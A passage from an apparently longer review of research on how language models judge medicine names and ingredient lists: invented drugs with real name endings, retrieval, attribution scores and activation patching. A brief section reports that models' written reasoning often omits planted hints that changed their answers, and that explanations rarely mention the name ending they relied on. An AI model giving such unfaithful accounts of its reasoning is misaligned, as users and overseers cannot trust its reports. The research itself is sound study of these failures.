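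Accuracy rose from 50% to 82.27%, or 181 right answers out of 220. Recall stayed at 100%, so the model still accepted all 110 true lists. Precision was 73.82%, which means that it also accepted 39 of the 110 false lists and rejected the other 71.

With retrieval, the model became much better at rejecting false lists, but it was still biased toward saying yes. It said yes to 68% of the questions, although only half the lists were correct. All 39 of its mistakes were false lists that it accepted, which was more than a third of the false lists. These results contradict Li and colleagues' statement that with retrieval "no obvious answer bias can be observed".

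The improvement is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers took the 220 recipes from the pharmacopoeia, so it contains the answers. When the search finds the right entry, the model doesn't need to know anything about the medicine. It only has to compare two lists, which a short computer program could do without a mistake. If the user's list is false, half of the items differ.

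The 39 errors could have two causes. The search may have missed the right entry, and the model may then have gone back to saying yes. This is plausible because the question names several herbs and the pharmacopoeia has entries on herbs as well as medicines, so the search may have returned herb entries instead of the recipe. A missed entry would go unnoticed for true lists, where yes is the correct answer. Alternatively, the search may have found the right entry and the model may have misjudged it. Li and colleagues don't report how many errors had each cause.

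Research on automated fact-checking shows that missing evidence and errors of judgement can both be common. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), one system gave 56 wrong verdicts despite having all the evidence when it searched a selected collection of documents. When it searched the full collection, it made 20 such errors and 37 others where the collection didn't contain the necessary evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), replacing the retrieved documents with the correct ones raised the accuracy of language models by 14 to 22 percentage points. Li and colleagues could do the same by giving the model the right entry every time. If it still accepted a false list, that would be an error of judgement.

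They also changed the reference text and the instructions at the same time, so it is unclear which helped. The instruction about when to answer "No" might by itself have broken the model's habit of saying yes. They would need to test the new instructions and the new reference text separately to find out. The reference text probably accounted for most of the improvement, since instructions can't supply a recipe, but retrieval doesn't always help. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, the same model with the same prompt did better with retrieved documents on one set of claims and worse on another. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TCMPHal*, a test of whether models can spot false answers about Chinese medicines, found that search results added very little for models that reason before answering. A web search is less certain to find the right recipe than a search of the book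 it came from, which may explain some of the difference.

### Why the test does not isolate names

This experiment changes only the contents, so it can't show that a model relied on the name, although Li and colleagues count it as further evidence that models do.

Suppose a model accepted any list that included the ingredient in the medicine's name. For Saiga Horn Capsules, it would accept a false list that still contained saiga horn and reject one that didn't. The researchers chose which ingredients to replace at random, so the named ingredient should have been missing from about half of the false lists for medicines named after an ingredient.

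The models that said yes to everything don't fit this description. They must have accepted some lists that lacked the herb in the medicine's name, which a literal reader would have rejected. Their answers are therefore evidence against reliance on names, but only weak evidence, because a strong habit of saying yes could hide a smaller effect of the name.

The errors with retrieval don't show that the name overrode the stated contents either. If the right entry was in the prompt, the model disregarded the contents listed there, but it may have done so for reasons unrelated to the name, such as trusting the user's list or tending to say yes.

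### Scoring the herb in the name separately

Li and colleagues could test reliance on names directly by rescoring the answers they already have. They would take the false lists for medicines that have an ingredient in their name and sort them by whether that ingredient was kept or replaced.

Sanqi Shangyao Capsules are a convenient example. According to Li and colleagues, they contain sanqi, two kinds of aconite, elder, drynaria (a fern), safflower, red peony and borneol. Here are two false lists, each with four right ingredients and the same four wrong ones:

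- **Sanqi kept:** sanqi, safflower, red peony, borneol, astragalus, poria, fritillary bulb, ophiopogon root
- **Sanqi replaced:** drynaria, safflower, red peony, borneol, astragalus, poria, fritillary bulb, ophiopogon root

The lists are equally wrong and differ in only one herb. Each way of answering predicts a different set of replies.

| How the model answers | True list | Sanqi kept | Sanqi replaced |
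|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the recipe and checks the list against it | Yes | No | No |
| Looks for the herb in the name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Says yes to everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Says no to everything | No | No | No |

Real models will mix these, so we have to compare rates. Suppose that 40 of the 110 false lists belong to medicines with an ingredient in their name, and that 20 of these lists keep that ingredient while 20 replace it. GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted 69% of all false lists, which would be about 28 of these 40. If it accepted 14 in each group, the ingredient in the name made no difference. If it accepted 18 of the lists that kept the ingredient and 10 of the others, it was probably relying on the name to some extent. With groups this small, only a large gap would be strong evidence of this.

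Even a large gap could have a cause other than reliance on the name. The herb in the name is often the most important one in the recipe, and a model that has learned only part of the recipe may well have learned that herb. It would then notice the absence of sanqi more often than the absence of borneol, as a pharmacist would, because sanqi is the more important ingredient.

To test whether a model is relying on a product's name, a tester could compare Dachuanxiong Oral Liquid and Tianshu Capsule, which share the main ingredients chuanxiong and gastrodia. For each product, the tester could offer two false lists, one pairing chuanxiong with a wrong herb and the other pairing gastrodia with the same wrong herb. If the model prefers the list with chuanxiong for both products, it probably treats chuanxiong as the more important ingredient. If it prefers that list only for Dachuanxiong, the name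 is the more likely reason.

This scoring would detect only literal reliance on names. A model could instead infer from "injury medicine" what the capsules are for and accept any list of herbs that suited injuries. It could then give the same answer whether or not sanqi was on the list.

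## Invented drugs with real drug-name endings

A tester can't be sure how much of the recipe for a real medicine, such as Sanqi Shangyao Capsules, a model has learned. Mo and colleagues avoided this problem by asking nine language models about drugs that don't exist.

The researchers started with an American Medical Association (AMA) list of 655 drug-name endings, which gives the drug class each ending signals and an example drug. They dropped two examples with irregular names, leaving 653 real drugs. For each drug, they made up two more names.

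| Name | Beginning | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Ampicillin (real drug) | Real | Real |
| Dimicillin (invented drug) | Meaningless | Real |
| Dimiglimto (nonsense word) | Meaningless | Meaningless |

The meaningless beginnings are easy to pronounce and appear in neither Wikipedia nor the Merriam-Webster dictionary, so the models had probably rarely or never seen them in training. Each is as long as the beginning it replaces. Mo and colleagues also searched Google for every invented drug name and found no medicine with that exact spelling in the first ten results.

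### The two tests

The first test was multiple choice. The question was "What is dimicillin?", and the shuffled options were the definition of the drug class that the ending signals, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". The correct answer for both dimicillin and dimiglimto is "non-existent drug".

The second test used open questions like those a patient might ask. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a question about each real drug, and Mo and colleagues replaced the drug's name with an invented one, as in "Is dimicillin effective and appropriate for treating bacterial infections?" This wording presupposes that dimicillin is a medicine and includes its supposed use. They put the nonsense words into the same questions, so the wording can't explain why a model accepts dimicillin and rejects dimiglimto, though it may well make the model more likely to accept both.

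Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged whether each reply treated the name as a real medicine. To check its judgments, two people labelled 300 replies by hand. Claude agreed with them on 92.3%, with a precision of 95% and a recall of 84%. If "treats it as real" was the positive label, as seems likely, these figures mean that Claude counted 101 such replies and the people counted 114. Claude wrongly included 5 and missed 18, so the study's acceptance rates are probably a little too low.

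### Results by model

Four of the nine models were fairly large or commercial: Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini, and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. The other five had 7 billion parameters. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are general chatbots, and OLMo-3-7B-Think is a version of OLMo that reasons before it answers. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B and Meditron3-7B are medical models made by training Qwen2.5 further.

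In both tests, the models accepted invented drugs more often than nonsense words. The ending alone was enough to make a model choose the matching drug class or discuss the drug as if it existed.

For three of the small models, Mo and colleagues publish results for several groups of drugs. Combining the groups gives these overall rates.

| Model | Real drugs: chose the class | Invented drugs: chose the class | Real drugs: treated as real | Invented drugs: treated as real |
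|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 43% | 23% | 55% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 54% | 25% | 74% | 36% |
| Meditron3-7B | 63% | 33% | 86% | 71% |

The first two columns come from the multiple-choice test and the last two from the open questions. A model picking options at random would choose the class 25% of the time, so OLMo's 23% and Qwen's 25% for invented drugs aren't enough on their own to show that the ending had an effect. But the models chose the class less often for nonsense words, which suggests that it did.

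Meditron is Qwen with extra medical training. In the open questions, Meditron accepted 12 percentage points more of the real drugs than Qwen did, but 35 points more of the invented ones. Youden's J, here the share of real drugs accepted minus the share of invented drugs accepted, is 0.38 for Qwen and 0.15 for Meditron. The medical training seems to have made the model more likely to accept any name as a drug, and worse at telling which drugs exist. HuatuoGPT showed a similar tendency. Both medical models often treated the nonsense words as medicines too, so the endings can't fully explain why Meditron accepted 71% of the invented drugs.

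OLMo accepted the fewest real drugs of the three, rejecting or failing to recognise almost half of them, yet it still accepted 39% of the invented ones. Its J of 0.16 is about as low as Meditron's.

In the multiple-choice test, the larger models (Llama 3.1 and the two Gemini models) did worse on invented drugs than the 7-billion-parameter models, choosing the class that matched the ending more often. An ending such as *-cillin* can mislead a model only if the model knows what it means. OLMo picked the right class for only 43% of real drugs, so some of its apparent caution about invented ones must come from not knowing the endings.

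Mo and colleagues then asked the models to think through the evidence and give a short rationale before answering. This made them less likely to accept invented drugs and nonsense words, but also slightly less likely to recognise real drugs. So part of the improvement came from the models rejecting names more often, whether real or invented.

They also asked "What is dimicillin?" without answer options or a medical condition. The models still tended to describe the invented drugs as real medicines, so the leading wording of the patient-style questions isn't the whole explanation. They then joined real drug-name endings to everyday words to make names like "tablecillin". The models tended to treat these as medicines too, though a reader who noticed the word "table" might suspect a joke. Meditron was the most easily misled in both tests, and OLMo-3-7B-Think the least.

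### How many endings work reliably

The averages don't show whether *-cillin* misleads a model every time or only with certain beginnings, so Mo and colleagues tried ten beginnings with each ending on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They write in one place that some endings have a consistent effect, and in an appendix that many do.

The number of endings that count as stable depends on the standard used. For the open questions, Mo and colleagues measured the model's probability of answering "Yes" rather than "No". They called an ending stable if the average probability over its ten names, minus one standard deviation (a measure of spread), was above one half. A model that answered "Yes" to every name would pass this test for every ending, just as a model that accepts every ingredient list gets perfect recall.

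A stricter comparison, which they also made, sets each invented drug against ten nonsense names. Let *d* be the probability of the class definition (or of "Yes") for the invented drug, minus the same probability for a nonsense name. The effect counts as reliable only if

mean of *d* − standard deviation of *d* > 0.1

On the multiple-choice test, 147 of the 653 invented drugs passed with OLMo (23%), 216 with Qwen (33%) and 202 with Meditron (31%). On the open questions, none stood out clearly enough from the nonsense names to pass with any of the three models. The ending could still affect answers to the open questions on average, since a modest difference will fail this standard if answers vary a lot from one nonsense name to the next.

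The endings with the strongest effects mostly belong to drugs that block a particular protein, such as the PARP, EGFR, KRAS and MEK inhibitors used against cancer. Mo and colleagues attribute this to the endings' consistent meanings. A model that has learned such an ending can generate many details about the class, including which protein the drug blocks, and all of them will sound specific to the drug.

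### Is inferring a class a mistake?

One might object that the models used the endings as WHO intended, and that a pharmacist who saw "dimicillin" on a prescription would also think of penicillin.

A model also can't be certain that a drug doesn't exist, because new drugs get names all the time and many names are rare. Mo and colleagues searched OLMo's training text for the 653 real drugs and found no mention of 37. If OLMo called every unfamiliar name a non-existent drug, it would be wrong about these.

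This is a good objection to the multiple-choice test, which has no option for "I don't know this drug, but the name suggests a penicillin". A careful pharmacist without a reference book might reasonably choose the class definition over "non-existent drug", and Mo and colleagues would count that as an error.

This objection is much weaker for the open questions, where a model can qualify its answer. A model can correctly write that the name "dimicillin" looks like a penicillin, but not that dimicillin is effective against bacterial infections, because no such drug exists. The ending *-cillin* doesn't support claims about doses, side effects or clinical trials. A good reply would say that the drug is unfamiliar, mention what the ending suggests and ask the user to check the spelling.

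Claude's labels don't separate that reply from a bad one, because Claude was told to count any discussion of the name in a medical context as acceptance, which could include a cautious guess. Mo and colleagues therefore had a model check the replies labeled as acceptance from three models for any sign of uncertainty, including words like "may" and "possibly".

| Model | Hedged when accepting invented drugs | Hedged when accepting real drugs |
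|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.8% | 5.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| Meditron3-7B | 33.6% | 41.9% |

Few of the accepting replies were cautious guesses, then, at least for Gemini. More troublingly, all three models hedged less often about invented drugs than about real ones, though the difference was sometimes slight, so a user could not have told from the tone of a reply that something was wrong.

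The replies also made claims that went well beyond the drug's class. Mo and colleagues checked the claims in 70 replies that treated an invented drug as real. In 22 replies, every claim was true of some real drug. The other 48 contained claims that fit no real drug, either mixed with claims that did (33 replies) or on their own (15 replies).

When the facts did come from a real drug, the model had often presented the invented name as a brand name or another name for that drug. The user then gets information about a different medicine. The model may confuse the two because of the invented name's ending, but the cause could also be a general resemblance between the names, as when a person misreads a label.

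The models' explanations also seldom mentioned the ending. In a separate multiple-choice test, Mo and colleagues asked for an explanation along with each answer, using 70 invented names based on real drugs whose endings had a strong influence on the models. Qwen chose the class that matched the ending 41 times and mentioned the ending in 8 of those answers. Meditron chose it 42 times and mentioned the ending in 2, and OLMo chose it 26 times and mentioned the ending in 12. A model's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached an answer, so an explanation that omits the ending doesn't show that the ending played no part. But without that information, a guess from spelling looks to the user like knowledge of the drug.

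It is therefore reasonable to fill a gap by guessing a drug's class from its ending. The mistake is to present the guess as fact and then add details that the ending can't support. Counting how many invented names a model accepts doesn't measure how serious those details are. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, raise this problem for a test of five models in orthodontics, which includes 45 questions about things that don't exist. They point out that a made-up reference and a made-up treatment protocol each count as one error, although a dentist who acted on them would do very different things. Similarly, calling dimicillin an antibiotic is much less dangerous than giving a dose for it.

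### Names without a telling ending

The nonsense words in Mo and colleagues' study suggest that a name can pass as a drug without a real drug-name ending. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied whether language models can recognise fabricated medications. Mo and colleagues report that models mistook the names of Pokémon, creatures from a Japanese video-game series, for real drugs when the names appeared in medication lists.

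Pokémon names don't come from WHO, so they don't signal a drug class. Unlike dimiglimto, they refer to something, and a model has probably read a lot about the better-known ones. If it still mistakes such a name for a medicine, the most likely cue is the surrounding medication list, where it has good reason to expect a drug.

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, ran a larger test of the setting's influence. They wrote 300 fictional patient cases, which doctors checked, and put one made-up detail in each: a laboratory test, a sign found on examination or a scan, or a disease. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". Omar and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if the model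 elaborated on the made-up detail.

Six models gave 5,400 answers. Without a warning, they elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. Adding a line to the prompt warning that the information might be inaccurate lowered the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o, the best of the six, went from 53% to 23%. The warning therefore cut the average by a third and GPT-4o's rate by more than half, though in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, one of the researchers says that it cut errors "nearly in half". Setting the models to always give their most probable answer made no significant difference, and shorter cases produced slightly more errors than longer ones.

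The effect of the warning helps explain the errors. A single line of caution can't teach a model which blood tests exist. If it stops the model from elaborating on serum neurostatin, the model must already have been able to flag the term as doubtful, but went along with the user instead. A doctor reading a colleague's notes would usually do the same, since case notes don't normally contain deliberate errors. However, the drop in errors doesn't prove that the models identified the false details, because a warned model might also flag true ones.

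These terms also contain clues to their meaning. "Serum neurostatin" sounds like a substance in the blood that has to do with nerves, and "cardiac spiral sign" nearly describes the finding it names. Some of what the models wrote about these terms may have come from the names themselves, much as with dimicillin. Omar and colleagues' rates therefore measure the combined effect of the name and the setting. Mo and colleagues can separate the two by comparing dimicillin with dimiglimto.

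In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on the newer GPT-5. According to *New model, old risks*, a summary of the study by the company OwnYourAI, GPT-5 elaborated on 65% of the false details without a warning and 7.67% with one. GPT-5 was thus more easily misled than GPT-4o without the warning, but the warning helped it far more.

*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* summarises a benchmark in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which larger models tended to accept fewer fabricated medical claims, though with exceptions. In Mo and colleagues' multiple-choice test, however, drug endings misled larger models more easily. A likely reason for the difference is that a false claim often conflicts with something a larger model has learned, while dimicillin fits what it has learned about *-cillin*. Models in the benchmark were also more likely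 to accept fabricated information when it appeared in the formal prose of a hospital discharge note, which again suggests that the setting matters.

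## How much of a model's knowledge of real drugs comes from the ending

A model can identify the invented drug dimicillin as an antibiotic only from the ending of its name. With a real drug such as ampicillin, the model may also have learned about the drug from its training data, and either source would lead to the right answer. Mo and colleagues tried to estimate how much each source contributes for the 653 real drugs on which they based their invented ones.

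### Four versions of each name

Their method replaces the beginning of a drug's name, the ending, or both with nonsense of the same length, and compares the model's answers. For ampicillin, the four versions could look like this (the probabilities are made up for the example):

| Name | Beginning | Ending | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ampicillin | Real | Real | 0.70 |
| Dimicillin | Meaningless | Real | 0.60 |
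| Ampiglimto | Real | Meaningless | 0.25 |
| Dimiglimto | Meaningless | Meaningless | 0.20 |

In the multiple-choice test, this is the probability the model gives to the definition of the drug class, out of four options. For the open questions, such as whether ampicillin is effective for bacterial infections, it is the probability of "Yes" rather than "No".

The total signal is the probability for the real name minus the probability for the complete nonsense word, here 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. Three scores divide it up:

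ending score = [p(dimicillin) − p(dimiglimto)] / total signal = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

beginning score = [p(ampiglimto) − p(dimiglimto)] / total signal = 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1

whole-name score = [p(ampicillin) − p(dimicillin) − p(ampiglimto) + p(dimiglimto)] / total signal = 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.1

Mo and colleagues call these the affix, stem and holistic scores. The holistic, or whole-name, score measures the part of the signal that appears only when the right beginning and ending occur together. The three scores always add up to 1. If a model had learned the word "ampicillin" as a unit and had learned nothing about *-cillin*, it would give all three altered names a probability of about 0.20, and the whole-name score would be 1. The researchers repeated the calculation with ten sets of nonsense for each drug and averaged the results.

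A high ending score means that the ending alone would have been enough to answer the question. The model may still have learned more about the drug. For example, a model that has learned a lot about ampicillin, as well as what *-cillin* means, might give the right definition a probability of 0.95 for ampicillin and 0.93 for dimicillin, and the ending score would be close to 1. Testing the model's knowledge of the drug itself would require a question that can't be answered from the ending, such as how ampicillin differs from other penicillins.

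### Scores above 1

The scores can be above 1 or below 0, unlike shares of a whole. For antazoline, an antihistamine used in eye drops, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct has an ending score of 2.27 and a whole-name score of −1.52 on the open question. An ending score above 1 usually means that the model gave "Yes" a higher probability for invented drugs with that ending than for the real drug. For example, if the probability were 0.40 for the real name, 0.65 with only the ending kept, 0.25 with only the beginning kept and 0.20 with neither, the ending score would be 2.25, the beginning score 0.25 and the whole-name score −1.5.

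OLMo's written reply suggests why a model might show more confidence in an invented drug than in a real one. When asked whether antazoline is effective for allergic conjunctivitis, OLMo replied that the drug is not a standard treatment, but did not dispute that it exists. Mo and colleagues use the probability of "Yes" as a proxy for treating the drug as real, but a model may also answer no because it treats a real drug as unsuitable.

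This seems to happen often. For 334 drugs, OLMo's probabilities on the open questions did not reliably separate the real name from nonsense. "Yes" was the more probable answer for only 23% of them, but OLMo's written replies treated 48% as real.

Averaging can also push a score above 1. Each score is the mean of ten ratios, and a ratio can be very large when a nonsense word gets almost the same probability as the real drug. If nine ratios are 0.8 and the tenth is 5, the average is 1.22, even though the ending accounted for most but not all of the signal in nine of the ten cases. Averaging the differences before dividing would reduce this problem.

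### How the 653 drugs divide

Mo and colleagues first set aside drugs without a reliable total signal, meaning those for which the mean of the ten differences minus their standard deviation was 0.1 or less. They classified each remaining drug by its highest score, or as mixed if its top two scores were less than 0.1 apart.

| Model and test | Ending | Whole name | Beginning | Mixed | No reliable signal |
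|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
| OLMo, open questions | 80 | 172 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Qwen, open questions | 110 | 187 | 60 | 38 | 258 |
| Meditron, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 9 | 46 | 242 |
| Meditron, open questions | 39 | 97 | 23 | 20 | 474 |

The ending seems to matter more if one counts only the drugs with a reliable signal. In the multiple-choice test, OLMo depended mainly on the ending for 18% of all the drugs, but for 45% of those with a reliable signal. For those drugs, the share was between 45% and 51% across the three models in the multiple-choice test, and between 22% and 28% for the open questions.

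The difference between the two tests makes sense because the right option in the multiple-choice test is the definition of the drug's class, which the ending indicates. Whether a drug suits a particular condition depends more on the individual drug, and on that test the whole name mattered more than the ending in all three models.

The largest group in every row is the drugs with no reliable signal. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), a post by the institute that develops OLMo, takes this as a sign that OLMo "knows less about drugs than it lets on". That is a fair reading for the multiple-choice test, where OLMo chose the right class for only 21% of these drugs, Qwen for 13% and Meditron for 24%, all no better than the 25% expected from random picks.

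The total signal, which is the gap between a model's answers for the real name and for a nonsense word, is a weaker measure for the open questions. A model that answers "Yes" to both has no gap, however much it knows. Meditron had no reliable signal for 474 drugs, but it treated 83% of them as real in its written replies because it accepts almost any name as a drug. The models that accepted every ingredient list pose the same problem.

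For identifying a drug's class, the ending is a good shortcut. The table gives the share of right answers in the two main groups.

| Model | Multiple choice: ending | Multiple choice: whole name | Open questions: ending | Open questions: whole name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 74% | 76% | 59% | 70% |
| Qwen | 80% | 79% | 82% | 85% |
| Meditron | 85% | 89% | 82% | 99% |

For the open questions, an answer counts as "right" if it treats the drug as real, even if everything else in it is wrong. These figures are therefore weak evidence of the quality of the advice.

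Several checks suggest that the groups don't simply result from the chosen cut-offs. Moderate changes to the cut-offs left the overall results much the same. How a model splits a name into pieces had no significant link to the ending score. Mo and colleagues also recalculated the scores with the invented drug in place of the real one. In the multiple-choice test, 58% to 70% of the drugs in the ending group stayed there, while 74% to 82% of those in the whole-name group no longer had a reliable signal. One would expect this if models rely on the ending for the first group and on the whole name for the second.

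The method needs the model's probabilities, which the makers of many closed models don't provide, so Gemini and GPT-5-mini have no scores. The three models with scores all have about 7 billion parameters. Larger models have probably learned more endings, but they have also learned more about individual drugs, so it is hard to predict how much of their knowledge of real drugs comes from the ending.

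### Rare and common drugs

OLMo's training text is public, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug appears in it. The counts range from zero to a million or more. The researchers compared these counts with the scores using rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Score | Correlation with frequency, multiple choice | Correlation with frequency, open questions |
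|---|---|---|
| Ending | −0.21 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Beginning | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.22 |
| Whole name | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The more often OLMo had seen a drug, the more its answers tended to depend on the whole name. According to Ai2, OLMo also relied more on the ending for rarer drugs, but this is true only of the multiple-choice test. All these correlations are weak. A correlation of −0.21 means frequency accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranking of ending scores. Adjusting for how strongly the model recognised the real name gave similar results. The correlations also leave out drugs with no reliable signal, so they don't show how frequency affects the drugs OLMo recognises least.

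Mo and colleagues also tested saved versions of OLMo from different stages of its training. They used 50 drugs for which knowledge of the class depended on the name's ending and 50 for which it depended on the whole name. They put each name into sentences of the form "[drug] is a type of [class]" and compared the probability of the right class with that of an unrelated one.

For the drugs that depended on the ending, the preference for the right class developed early in training, and at nearly the same pace for the real drug and its invented counterpart. For the other drugs, it developed later, and mainly for the real drug. A likely reason is that a model learns about *-cillin* from every penicillin named in its training text, but about a particular penicillin only from passages that mention it. The size of the gap between real and invented names is less informative, because the researchers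 chose the two groups by the size of that gap.

### Explanations that leave out the ending

The models' explanations mentioned the ending even less often for real drugs than for invented ones. Mo and colleagues picked 70 real drugs whose scores showed dependence on the ending and asked the three models to explain their multiple-choice answers. The explanations mentioned the ending for 3 of OLMo's 56 correct answers, 3 of Qwen's 51 and 1 of Meditron's 65.

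The difference was largest for OLMo, which mentioned the ending in almost half of its answers that matched the class for invented versions of these drugs. This may be because a model can support its choice for ampicillin with facts about the drug, and that explanation may be sound even if the ending would have been enough. There are no facts to cite about dimicillin, so an explanation that doesn't mention the ending has to rest on something false.

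Models also leave out other influences on their answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave twelve reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain wrong answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in its written reasoning 70% of the time. The figure for OLMo-3-7B-Think, a relative of the OLMo model discussed here, was 57%.

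A cruder keyword search found references to the hint in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the final answers, the part most users read. The model can easily quote a hint because it is a whole sentence, but it may never treat an ending, which is only part of a word, as separate evidence. Changing the name and asking again is therefore a better test than asking the model for its reasons.

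### Facts borrowed from related drugs

The ending of a drug's name can lead a model to the correct class and still lead it to make mistakes about the individual drug. Mo and colleagues give two examples from OLMo's answers to the open questions.

The first is the reply about antazoline, which OLMo described as a drug that narrows blood vessels. Naphazoline works that way, but antazoline is an antihistamine. OLMo then recommended antihistamines for allergic conjunctivitis, so a user who trusted the answer would reject a suitable drug, thinking it wasn't an antihistamine.

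The shared ending could explain why OLMo mixed up antazoline and naphazoline, particularly because WHO uses *-azoline* both for antihistamines and for drugs that narrow blood vessels. But some eye drops contain both drugs, so their names probably often appear together in OLMo's training data, which could have caused the mix-up whatever their endings.

The second example is seliciclib, an experimental cancer drug. OLMo listed the target proteins of better-known drugs ending in *-ciclib* as seliciclib's, and credited it with the results of the MONALISA trials, which tested ribociclib. It concluded that seliciclib can be effective in some advanced breast cancers. The ending explains much of this answer, but not all of it. OLMo also gave "ABT-199" as another name for seliciclib, which is the code name of venetoclax, a leukaemia drug with a different ending.

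For comparison, Mo and colleagues present replies about two drugs with high whole-name scores, the antibiotic minocycline and the sleeping pill zolpidem. They found no facts borrowed from related drugs in either reply, though the one about zolpidem mentions an extended-release version called "Zolpimistine", a name OLMo seems to have made up. Four hand-picked replies aren't enough to show that drugs with high ending scores lead to more mix-ups in general. That would require checking the replies for all 80 drugs in OLMo's ending group and all 172 in its whole-name group, and comparing drugs that are equally common in the training text, since models have learned less about rare drugs anyway.

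### Where in the model the ending takes effect

The scores compare a model's answers. To find where inside the model the ending has its effect, Mo and colleagues used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal activity from one run to another.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. Each of the model's layers (OLMo-3-7B-Instruct has 32) updates every token's activations using information from earlier tokens. The activations for the last token of the prompt then determine what the model writes next.

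Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the technique with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but at one chosen layer and token, replace the activations with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris.
4. Repeat this for other layers and tokens.

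If replacing the activations at one point moves the answer, that point carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions.

In the drug experiment, dimicillin replaces the Louvre and dimiglimto replaces the Colosseum. The researchers copied the activations for one token at one layer and measured how much this raised the probability of the class definition (or of "Yes"). The names had to have the same number of tokens so that the positions lined up, and the model had to respond differently to the real drug and the nonsense word. These requirements left 168 sets of names, with 56 different endings.

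In both OLMo and Qwen, copying had a strong effect at the last token of the drug's name, in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt, in later layers. The models appear to form information about the drug class at the end of the name and later pass it to the point where they produce the answer. Copying had much less effect when the name kept its real beginning instead of its real ending.

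The researchers examined Meditron only on the multiple-choice test, where it showed a similar pattern. Copying the last token of the name raised the probability of the class definition by up to 0.18 (at layer 4), and copying the last token of the prompt raised it by up to 0.27 (at layer 25). Copying the first token of the name made almost no difference.

The researchers also copied activations from the real drug. This had about the same effect as copying from the invented drug with the same ending for drugs in the ending group, but a larger effect for drugs in the whole-name group. These results fit the scores, as expected, because the scores come from the same models' responses to the same kinds of names.

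Part of the pattern has little to do with drugs. Dimicillin and dimiglimto differ only in their endings, so copying the last tokens of the name in a very early layer is close to replacing the ending. The later shift to the end of the prompt is also common, and *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports it for sentences about linguists and actors.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how twelve models combine pieces such as "po" and "or" into words. The models did this at the last piece, within the first 6% to 30% of their layers, or about layers 2 to 10 in a 32-layer model. The ending of a drug name takes effect in a similar range, so this may be part of how models read any word made of several pieces.

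Another study of drug knowledge also points to the early layers. In *Tracing Pharmacological Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Khwaja, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked two models with 8 billion parameters which of two compounds belonged to a certain class, and changed the class, for example from "vasoconstrictor agents" to "bronchoconstrictor agents". Copying activations for the class name had an effect in the first ten layers, and the effect was strongest at the name's middle tokens rather than its last one. That may be because the two class names in this example start differently but both end in "agents".

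Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tested whether models' internal activity differs between shortcuts and learned facts when they answer questions about people and places. They separated guesses based on names, such as that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden, from facts that the models had probably memorised. Memorised facts depended on the middle layers, while guesses from names depended on late layers at the end of the prompt.

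This seems to conflict with the early effect of drug endings, but Saynova and colleagues looked at one component of each layer instead of all its activations, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that differences in method can change the results. The two studies may also partly agree, since drug endings had a late effect too. For now, no particular layer has activity that reliably marks an answer as a guess from the name.

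Copying activations into the nonsense word shows that they are sufficient to bring back the class, but not that they are necessary when the model answers questions about a real drug. To test necessity, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the reverse experiment, which here would mean copying activations from dimiglimto into a run on ampicillin and checking whether the model still identifies ampicillin as a penicillin.

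In a related experiment, Mo and colleagues paired invented drugs that had the same ending, where OLMo assigned one to the class and called the other non-existent. They trained a "direction", a fixed combination of activations, so that swapping it between the two names would also swap the answers. The swap worked best in layers 7 to 10, where it changed OLMo's first choice to that of the other name in 45% of cases.

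Pushing the activations along this direction had a larger effect. At layer 8, the strongest reported push changed OLMo's answer to "non-existent drug" for 84% of the invented names it had confidently assigned to a class. Pushing the other way changed its answer to the class for 76% of the names it had confidently rejected. Pushing along a random direction had almost no effect.

This shows that the early-to-middle layers influence the answer. Mo and colleagues' conclusion that the direction represents reliance on the ending is less certain. Both names in each pair had the same ending, so the direction could instead control how readily OLMo accepts an unfamiliar name as a drug. The researchers tested the push only on invented names. If it also made OLMo reject real drugs such as ampicillin, it would be of little use for preventing mistakes about drugs that don't exist.

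## The same drug under its brand and generic names

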